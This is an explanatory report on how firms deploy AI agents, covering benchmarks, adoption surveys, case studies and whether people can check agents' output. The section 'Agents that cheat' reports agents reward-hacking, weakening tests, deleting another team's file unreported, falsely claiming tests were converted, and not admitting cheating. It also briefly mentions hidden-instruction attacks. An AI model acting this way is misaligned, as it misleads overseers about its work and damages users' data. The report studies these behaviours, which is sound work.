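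Barres and colleagues asked five models whether the agent had handled the two failed days well, without showing them the list of checks. All five said yes every time, and Fable 5.2 explained that "the slot is hers to schedule". The models had the relevant contract but disagreed with the human reviewers about whose decision it was.

When given more time to reason, models failed to do something required 30 per cent less often, but did something forbidden only 10 per cent less often. Agents also gave secrets away while refusing to reveal them. For example, a distributor's agent might tell one shop that it cannot discuss whether the shop next door is closing.

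People also found these workdays difficult. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals take the agent's place, some with an AI assistant. On the tasks where the researchers could compare them, the average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than the professionals on technical checks and 21 points higher on most checks involving other people. They scored about the same on discretion and fairness. The conditions favoured the agents, because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than normal. An experienced employee would already know, for example, who approves an offer to an advertiser.

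Even so, the comparison with people is useful, because a score of 70 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how a person would do. Barres and colleagues say that none of the most similar tests, including ORGWorld, reports scores for people in the agent's position. They kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so agents probably do better on ordinary office work than these results suggest.

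### Uneven ability

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, uses the term "Jagged AGI" for a system that matches most human experts at many computer tasks but falls well behind them at others. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he describes asking the model Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 governments to write the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent.

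Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan in a semester. He stopped before the business opened, partly because he feared it would give customers poor value for their money. He thought he could make a real attempt at running it with a few hours of human work a week. The trial is therefore good evidence that Fable can find a plausible product when asked, but it doesn't show whether Fable can sell that product.

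Mollick also had Fable turn a famously demanding 1941 literature course into a website. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but never found one on its own. Mollick could not always tell whether the model had poor taste or he had failed to say what he wanted. An employer has the same difficulty with a new employee, but after a year the employee will have learned much of what the employer likes.

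How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates did not fall on longer projects. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but they cannot yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

General rankings of models also don't reliably predict which one will do best on a particular task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both top Epoch's index of general ability, but Fable was 17 points ahead on Epoch's own work and Astra was ahead on GDPx. Fable also came first in ORGWorld but 12th in the vending simulation. A firm choosing an agent would learn more from trying several models on its own tasks.

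Scores are rising quickly but unevenly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index grew about sixfold in less than a year, and Anthropic's best score on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points in under a month, while OpenAI's did not change. In CoworkerBench, the three strongest set-ups failed 8.3 per cent of the checks unrelated to confidentiality, compared with 28.2 per cent for the three weakest, a rate about 70 per cent lower. On the confidentiality checks, they failed 31.4 per cent compared with 48.2 per cent, only about a third lower. The confidentiality comparison uses just 36 checks, and the human reviewers and the AI judge agreed least on these. If the difference holds up, the next model may fix an agent's spreadsheet mistakes, but stopping it from telling customers about each other's orders could take much longer.

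## Where have firms deployed agents, and what have they handed over?

Official surveys seldom count agents separately. Most record only whether a firm uses AI of any kind, so a distributor whose agent orders its stock counts the same as one whose manager drafts letters with a chatbot. One exception is *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025 and found that 16 per cent used AI. Of those, 7 per cent used agents, or about 1 per cent of all the businesses.

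Agents have improved a lot since then, so the share is probably higher now. But simpler tools still seem far more common. The Banque de France (2026) surveyed firms with 20 or more employees in spring 2026. Of those using generative AI, 85 per cent used it to produce text, and a much smaller share used agents.

### How many firms use any AI?

The largest US survey is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The figure was 24.6 per cent by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tracks the survey.

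Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest surveys and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 per cent of those with one to four. Use also varies by industry. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives rates of 39.7 per cent for the information sector and about 14 per cent for retail.

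Changes in the survey's wording make it hard to compare these figures with older ones. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that measured use jumped from about 10 to about 18 per cent when the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function. Willison notes that in October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. Any sudden change in the next few results may be due to the new name.

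In the European Union, 20.0 per cent of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 per cent in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* says the figure covers firms with ten or more employees, and that national rates ranged from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark. For 2026, Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports 55 per cent, up 17 percentage points in a year, and the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports 18.5 per cent, up 6.3 points.

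The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, about three times the share in late 2023. Only 10 per cent of those businesses, or 3.5 per cent of all businesses of this size, said they used it extensively, though many large firms did not know how much they used it. In a European Central Bank survey in late 2025, 70 per cent of euro-area firms used AI but only 7 per cent used it intensively, Il Sole 24 Ore reports.

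Records of how people use AI come closer to measuring delegation. The Anthropic Economic Index of September 2025 sorted samples of Claude's use into automation, where a user hands over a whole task, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. Automation made up 77 per cent of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software, but only about half of use in the chat application. These are shares of one company's traffic, so they do not show how many firms have automated anything. A firm may also check an automated result later, in a system Anthropic can't see.

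### Why do other surveys report higher shares?

Many published figures for AI adoption are two or three times as high as the official ones. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of 18 per cent at the end of 2025 with a figure of 78 per cent from a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The Census figure is the share of firms that use AI, while the Atlanta figure is the share of the workforce employed at such firms.

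Suppose a town has 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000. If the large firm and nine of the small ones use AI, only 10 per cent of firms use it, but those ten employ 55 per cent of the workers. Weighting by employment has a smaller effect in the Census data, raising the share from 18 to 32 per cent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. That increase is less than a quarter of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent.

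Much of the remaining difference between the surveys seems to come from which firms answer. The economist John Haltiwanger, who helped design the Census questions, explains in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the Atlanta survey covers about 1,000 firms and leans towards large ones in industries that use a lot of AI. When he and his colleagues selected similar firms from the Census data, they got rates of 50 to 70 per cent. Allen suggests the results may also differ because Census respondents think the question refers only to substantial use, and because senior executives feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

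Executives can also report that their firm uses AI when it uses it very little. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Surveys by consultancies and vendors have their own problems. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. Of the 1,719 respondents, 36 per cent worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, though very few firms are that large. The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) surveyed 200 British business leaders and reports that 86 per cent of firms using AI saw a positive effect on revenue. In DSIT's larger survey a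 year earlier, 12 per cent of AI users reported higher revenue and 77 per cent reported no change. Gallagher and McKinsey both sell advice on AI.

Firm size can't explain every high figure. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of firms in a British Chambers of Commerce survey used AI, although 94 per cent of respondents were small or medium-sized. Firms that use AI may be more willing to answer surveys about it.

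Payment data don't depend on what people choose to report, but they also have a sampling problem. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a corporate card provider, and cover only businesses in its transaction sample. Any payment counts, so a monthly subscription has the same weight as a contract worth millions.

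| Source | Who is counted | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US firms with employees | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% |
| Eurostat, from data.europa.eu | EU enterprises with 10 or more employees | 2025 | 20.0% |
| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more employees | June 2026 | 35% |
| Ramp, from Benaich | Businesses in Ramp's payment data | Sept 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms of executives in four countries | Published early 2026 | 69% |
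| McKinsey, from Benaich | Organisations of respondents in 97 countries | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The best recent figure for agents in routine use comes from a consultancy survey, apparently McKinsey's, described in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. About 20 per cent of organisations, and 31 per cent of the larger ones, were scaling up coding agents, not counting firms that were only running a pilot. If this survey overstates the use of agents as much as such surveys overstate the use of AI, the share among ordinary firms would be perhaps 5 per cent. That is a guess, but a national statistics office could measure the share by adding one survey question.

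### Code at Anthropic

Software firms have gone furthest in handing work to agents, and Anthropic is the most advanced documented case. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September. Engineers there increasingly instruct agents and review the results instead of writing code line by line.

Code suits delegation because a firm can test it before using it, and can usually restore the old version if something goes wrong. But the share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure the share of decisions it makes. Suppose an engineer decides that customers need a spending limit, and Claude writes all 2,000 lines of code for it. Claude also makes hundreds of small choices that the engineer may mostly never notice, such as what happens when a payment arrives one second after the limit takes effect.

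Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. This second figure is closer to judgement because leading research can involve deciding what to try after an experiment fails, which nobody can specify beforehand.

Both figures need some caution, because Anthropic sells Claude and impressive figures help it sell more. The 26 per cent also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might classify work as led by Claude when the engineer would say she had led it. Anthropic's employees aren't typical users either. They know how the models behave and can change the company's tools whenever an agent gets stuck, so a distributor that bought the same model for its two programmers shouldn't expect the same results.

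### Accounts, suppliers and job interviews

Outside software, the best-documented deployments give AI a narrower job. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combines a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. The AI sorts transactions into accounts, so a payment to a garage might go under vehicle repairs. Accountants check its work, especially where it reports low confidence, and remain responsible for the finished books.

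Accountants who used AI supported 55 per cent more clients a week than those who didn't, and spent 8.5 per cent less of their time on data entry. Firms using it finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. Busy, well-organised accountants may have been quicker to adopt the software, which would explain part of the difference in client numbers.

In supply chains, Walmart uses software from Pactum to automate many of its negotiations with smaller suppliers, according to Trumpler and colleagues. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek and colleagues, 2022) describes the first trial. Walmart's buyers decided which terms the software could trade, such as faster payment in return for a discount, and set its limits. The software then bargained with each supplier by text. It reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers, took 11 days on average, and saved Walmart 1.5 per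 cent.

Walmart has too many suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with all of them, and it had offered many of the smaller ones standard terms. The software was therefore often making decisions that nobody had been making. A saving of 1.5 per cent on a small contract would hardly cover the cost of a buyer's time, but it is worthwhile if the bargaining costs almost nothing. The trial didn't compare the software with buyers negotiating with similar suppliers, so it shows little about whether the software bargains as well as a good buyer. The software was also more scripted than current agents.

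Hiring provides the strongest evidence, because researchers ran a randomised experiment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the experiment, which took place at a recruitment company filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. About 70,000 applicants had an interview with either a human recruiter or a voice AI that chose its own follow-up questions. Human recruiters then read or listened to the interviews and decided whom to hire.

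Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to be in the job a month later. The last result matters most. If recruiters had made more offers only because the AI's interviews made applicants look better than they were, more of the new employees should have left.

The AI was better than people at getting useful information out of a conversation, but people still evaluated that information, so the experiment supports dividing the work between them. The company would have had to let the AI make some of the offers to find out whether it could also choose whom to hire. The jobs were also fairly standard and had many applicants, so the result may not carry over to choosing a finance director.

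### Klarna brings back human staff

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The assistant could handle refunds, returns, cancellations and disputed payments on its own, though customers could ask for a human instead. After a month, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. The company estimated that this was equal to the work of 700 full-time employees.

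Early on, customers using Klarna's AI assistant settled problems in less than two minutes, down from 11, and 25 per cent fewer of them came back with the same problem. They were about as satisfied as customers who had talked to a person. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, became a prominent advocate of replacing office work with AI.

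In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, and that the quality of its service had suffered. The company started recruiting again, beginning with a small pilot. The new staff would work from home at hours they chose, and Klarna promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna kept the assistant and gave it more to do, although news reports often described the reversal as the company abandoning AI. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. The company had therefore reconsidered how many customers should have to deal with a machine, while leaving most routine conversations to the assistant.

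Klarna's first set of figures showed no sign of a problem. But a company can have shorter conversations, fewer repeat contacts and steady average satisfaction while serving a minority of customers badly. For example, someone whose refund went to a closed bank account may give up after three attempts and no longer count as a repeat contact. Whether this happened at Klarna isn't public. Siemiatkowski's conclusion that quality had fallen was a human judgement, which must have rested either on something other than those averages or on a changed view of how good the service should be.

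Klarna estimated the savings itself while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025. The figure of "the work of 853 employees" is also based on the assumption that every chat with the assistant would otherwise have needed an employee's time. Some customers probably ask the assistant questions they would once have answered by looking at their own account, because it is free and instant.

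### Jobs and layers of management

If agents had replaced many people's judgement, firms using them should employ fewer people, but so far few firms report that AI has reduced their employment. Tabarrok notes that in the Census survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0 per cent of firms said AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it, and 95.7 per cent reported no change. These percentages could be shares of all firms or only of those using AI. About 18 per cent of all firms used AI, so up to one user in nine cut jobs in the first case, and one in fifty in the second.

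The ONS found that 6 per cent of UK businesses using AI to improve their operations had reduced their headcount, 1 per cent had increased it and 63 per cent reported no change. Many of the others were unsure. These figures are self-reported, and a manager may not know whether AI is why she left a post unfilled.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more business functions or had invested more in reorganising around it. Letting employees use AI for their own tasks made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for both factors. This fits the history of factory electrification, in which the large effects came only when owners rearranged their factories. Haltiwanger is cautious about the result because the survey is almost a year old and covers only the early stages of AI adoption.

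There is less evidence on management layers, and it is mixed. The model by Banerjee and colleagues allows for fewer layers, but it contains no data on firms. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) uses CVs and job advertisements to measure US firms' investment in AI and the seniority of their staff. Firms that invested more came to have a larger share of junior employees and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. But the data come from before generative AI, when investing in AI mostly meant hiring specialists to build prediction software.

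*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) follows about 285,000 US firms and counts a firm as adopting generative AI if it advertised for people to introduce it. From 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell compared with other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer beginners, while their senior employment kept growing. A firm that stops hiring juniors ends up with more managers per employee, at least for a time. But technology firms adopted AI early and were also cutting back after a hiring boom, so it is difficult to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the cutbacks.

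GitHub created a natural experiment when it gave its coding assistant free to the maintainers of the most popular open-source projects. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) compared developers just above and just below the cutoff for free access, who were otherwise much alike. Those with the assistant spent more of their activity on coding and about a quarter less on managing the project. So AI may reduce the need for coordination by letting people do more alone. None of these studies records who reports to whom, so they can't show how agents affect the number of people a manager supervises.

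### Do the firms produce more?

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives reported that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the past three years. Yet in DSIT's survey, 56 per cent of firms using AI said that their employees had become more productive. The first survey included firms that did not use AI, but this explains only part of the difference, because 69 per cent of its firms did. DSIT's interviewers asked to speak to the person in charge of technology, who may see time savings that do not show up in the firm's accounts, or may want to believe that the technology works.

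Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is also unreliable, because successful firms adopt AI sooner. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use at more productive firms, and the Census working paper finds that firms using AI more widely perform better commercially. In both cases, AI use could be a cause of the better performance or a result of it.

A paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reposted in Chinese as *人工智能的采用、生产力与就业* ("AI adoption, productivity and employment"), tries to measure whether adopting AI itself makes firms more productive. It matches survey answers from European firms to their financial accounts, and uses AI adoption among similar US firms to predict which European firms would adopt it. A Spanish manufacturer's good year can't have caused American manufacturers to buy AI, so the result doesn't simply reflect successful firms being more likely to buy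 it. On this method, AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent on average. The gain came from more capital per worker, with no sign of job losses, and went mostly to medium-sized and large firms.

The method fails if something else, such as a surge in demand for certain products, made an industry both more productive and more likely to adopt AI on both sides of the Atlantic. The survey also covers all kinds of AI, so the 4 per cent is not an estimate for agents. It is still much more than the 1.4 per cent productivity gain that executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect from AI over the next three years. They also expect AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the same period.

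### Which decisions have moved?

Agents and similar systems now make many of firms' small, frequent decisions. They choose how to write a function, which account a payment belongs to, what to offer a small supplier, what to ask an applicant next and whether a shopper gets a refund. In each case people had already decided what the work was for, and in most cases someone could easily check or undo a bad choice. People still chose whom to hire, which terms Walmart would trade and how good Klarna's service should be.

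The surveys suggest a similar division. In the ONS survey, about 60 per cent of AI users use it to improve their operations, and far fewer use it to develop products or enter new markets. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 45 per cent of US firms using AI do so in strategy and business development, a larger share than in IT, but 66 per cent of users say that AI only helps people with their existing tasks. For example, a manager who asks a chatbot to criticise her plan for a second depot is using AI in strategy, but she still decides whether to open the depot.

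Trumpler and colleagues find the same arrangement in research on supply chains. Agents may reorder stock, schedule production and plan transport, while people set the limits and step in when something unusual happens. As an agent gets more autonomy, it first takes over carrying out tasks, then planning them, and eventually interpreting the goal, though a person sets the goal at every level.

This division doesn't prove that agents would be worse at the decisions people have kept. Firms may keep them because the law requires it, because managers don't want to give up their own jobs, or because a mistake would be expensive and nobody has enough cases to measure the error rate. Firms also tend to publicise deployments that worked. The division can also change quickly where a firm wants it to. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research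 to leading a quarter of it in six months.

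## How far do people trust agents' output, and can they check it?

A firm that lets an agent act within limits relies on someone to notice when the agent goes wrong. Suppose a buyer for a chain of shops says in a survey that she doubts her ordering agent, yet she approved 98 of its last 100 orders without opening them. Seven of the 100 contained a mistake. She relies heavily on the agent despite reporting low trust in it. Whether that reliance is warranted depends on what the mistakes cost compared with the time she saves. She may be right not to look if each mistake means a few surplus lamps, but she should have looked if one of the seven was an order for 4,000 lamps.

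Surveys mostly measure how much people say they trust agents' output. To measure how much people rely on it, researchers have to watch what people do with it. They also have to know which outputs were wrong to tell whether that reliance is warranted, so some experiments use documents whose errors the researchers already know.

### From aversion to reliance

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible because people who take an algorithm's advice have often not yet seen it fail. People may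 therefore trust an agent whose mistakes they haven't noticed more than a better agent that they have seen make one obvious mistake.

Recent work suggests that beliefs about accuracy explain only part of what people are willing to delegate. In a blog post, Buteau summarises an experiment in which company founders received either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI. Compared with the pessimistic version, the optimistic one raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to let AI work alone by about 4 points. But founders with similar beliefs about AI still differed widely in what they would delegate. The experiment measured intentions, so it can't show how closely these founders would have supervised an agent.

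Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. People with more confidence in the AI engaged less critically with its output, according to *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* (Dunham, 2026). This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It could also be sensible, if people were most confident on the tasks that AI does well. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody checked whether the output was right.

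### Calling an agent an employee

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, did know where the errors were. They recruited 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow chart. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed results from the 813 who passed an attention check.

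Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets and the others reviewed job descriptions. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied who had supposedly drafted them: an AI tool that the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to the manager, or a human employee called Alex.

Wiles and colleagues scored each review from 0 to 1 with a measure called F1:

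2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the manager flags. If the documents contain 20 errors and the manager flags 16 items, eight of them correctly, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44.

Managers could also request a further review. In the main version of this choice, a request earned them money if they had missed more than half the errors and lost them money if they had caught most of them. Finally, they divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

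| Outcome | All managers, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Managers with agents on the chart, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for further review | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility given to self | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

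Across all managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Among managers whose organisations already put agents on their organisation chart, it reduced the accuracy of their checking by about 16 per cent and increased requests for somebody else to review the work by about 44 per cent. The human label did not have the same effect, so the word "employee" alone can't explain the result.

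In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a manager whose firm had an agent called Kevin. When there were errors, people there asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Wiles and colleagues think the "AI employee" label works this way because a manager who drafts a budget with a tool feels that the errors are her own, but if an AI employee drafts it, she feels that she is supervising someone else's work.

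The result needs replication. If 23 per cent of the 813 managers had agents on their charts, the subgroup contained about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign managers to firms, and the firms with agents on their charts were more often large ones in technology or finance. However, when the researchers tested firm size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, none of them produced the same pattern.

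Some accounts of the study leave out this limit. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary by BCG, which employs three of the four researchers, reports 18 per cent fewer errors found and doesn't mention the subgroup. The practice made no measurable difference for most managers in the experiment, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was making human employees worse at their jobs.

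Two less publicised results matter at least as much for firms. First, the label did not significantly change how much authority managers wanted to give AI or how keen they were to adopt it, so a survey of attitudes would have missed the change in the subgroup's behaviour. Second, the reviews were poor under every label. The managers, about 60 per cent of whom had graduate degrees, scored an F1 of 0.48, which means they missed many errors, flagged many correct items, or both. The 20-minute limit probably contributed, but managers at work are often in a hurry too.

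In the comparison group, 98 per cent asked for a further review when it was free, and 45 per cent did when it could cost them money. A firm that makes second reviews free may end up with two people who each expect the other to read the document. Dunham (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that Wiles recommends giving every agent a human owner who answers for its work. The experiment didn't test whether this restores the missing scrutiny.

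### Asking an agent before the manager

Employees also rely on AI for help they once sought from colleagues. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which 68 per cent of workers said they would take an obvious question to an AI agent and 4 per cent to their manager. For drafting a difficult or high-stakes message, 54 per cent preferred an agent and 23 per cent a manager or colleague.

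The survey comes from Adobe, which sells AI software to businesses. It covered more than 1,000 full-time employees who already used AI every week, so it leaves out the people most likely to ask a manager. It also found that 92 per cent of AI users had adopted agents at work. That is far above the shares of firms using agents in official surveys, so many respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots as agents.

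People who take an obvious question to an agent instead of a manager don't necessarily trust the agent more. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a study of mixed teams, points out that delegating to AI carries fewer social risks, since people don't have to protect their reputation with a machine. A new driver may ask a chatbot what "short-dated" means because he doesn't want to look ignorant in front of the depot manager. The answer will probably be right, but if all the new drivers do this, the manager may not learn that her instructions confuse people.

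### Why is output hard to check?

The most obvious difficulty in checking agents' output is its volume. If ten agents each produce 30 documents a day and a careful check takes ten minutes, checking everything takes 50 hours a day, more than six people's full-time work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how to hand tasks to agents, treats as an open problem how many agents one expert can oversee before becoming too tired to do it reliably.

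Errors in an agent's output are also harder to spot because a language model writes equally fluent prose whether or not its facts are right. A careless human report often has misspelt names and columns that don't add up, so a busy reader knows where to slow down. The lack of such signs is part of why workslop is a burden to the people who receive it.

A reviewer may also lack the context that would reveal the mistake. An order for frozen peas can have the right price, supplier and quantity, and still be wrong because the depot's freezer broke down yesterday. Nothing in the order shows this, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help.

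Employees may also have good reasons of their own not to check. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a worker who delegates a task to AI saves effort but exposes the firm to errors, so workers delegate more than the firm would choose. *Delegation and Verification under AI* adds that very small differences in people's ability to check can lead to large differences in what they do.

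Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 per cent of an agent's orders are wrong, a check takes ten minutes, and each error that gets through takes the employee responsible four hours to fix. An employee who catches 85 per cent of errors when she checks saves herself an average of 0.05 × 0.85 × 240, or 10.2 minutes, per order, so checking is just worthwhile. A colleague who would catch 80 per cent saves only 9.6 minutes, so he stops checking. Her orders then have an error rate of 0.75 per cent and his have one of 5 per cent, although he is nearly as good at checking as she is. If each error also costs the firm $300, his checks would have saved it $12 per order for ten minutes of his time. He stops because, under the firm's arrangements, checking takes more of his time than it saves him, not because he is biased or unusually lazy.

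### Agents that cheat

Checking is harder still if an agent makes unfinished work look finished. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an agent satisfies the test of success without doing what the test was meant to measure. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

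In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheated if it tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that defeated the goal's purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

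| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. Rates in a firm could be lower, since many office tasks offer no shortcut worth taking.

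A low cheating rate also doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Gray Swan tested whether outsiders could take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email from a supplier. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two Gemini 4 models did best. A firm whose agent reads messages from strangers might give that result more weight than the cheating rate.

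*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real programming sessions. In a public collection of sessions, agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8 per cent and seriously weakened the checks on their work in 1.9 per cent. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then told the user that it had converted the tests. In sessions from Transluce, the research group where Zhang works, the rates were 0.1 per cent and zero. The two groups of users may have had different models and tasks, so a firm can't assume that either set of rates applies to it.

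Asking an agent what it did is a poor way to check its work. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some seem to have misunderstood the rules. A sincere misunderstanding can cost a firm as much as a deliberate trick, and the agent's own report can't be relied on to reveal either.

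### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to examine a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* calls the work an "independent assurance review", so the department was paying for a check on automated decisions.

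The report came out on 4 July 2025 and found widespread problems with the system. In August a welfare academic told a journalist that it contained a large number of errors, and the journalist contacted the department. In emails that DEWR later released, a deputy secretary called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. On 27 August another email from DEWR passed on a further query from the *Australian Financial Review*, this time about court cases that the report cited. The errors included references to academic work that does not exist, as Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts. (The $290,000 in the title is the contract's value in US dollars.)

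Deloitte then issued a corrected version and disclosed in its methods section that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps". The department had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own systems. In RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a reposted press article, the academic Christopher Rudge calls this a confession and concludes that the errors were AI hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Rudge also objects that Deloitte used AI for a core part of the analysis.

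On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter to the department's head, Natalie James. It refunded just over A$97,000 (CFO Dive), about 22 per cent of the contract's original value. Deloitte maintained that AI had not affected the report's substance, findings or recommendations (Motilal Oswal, *Deloitte to repay Aussie government for flawed AI report*, 2025).

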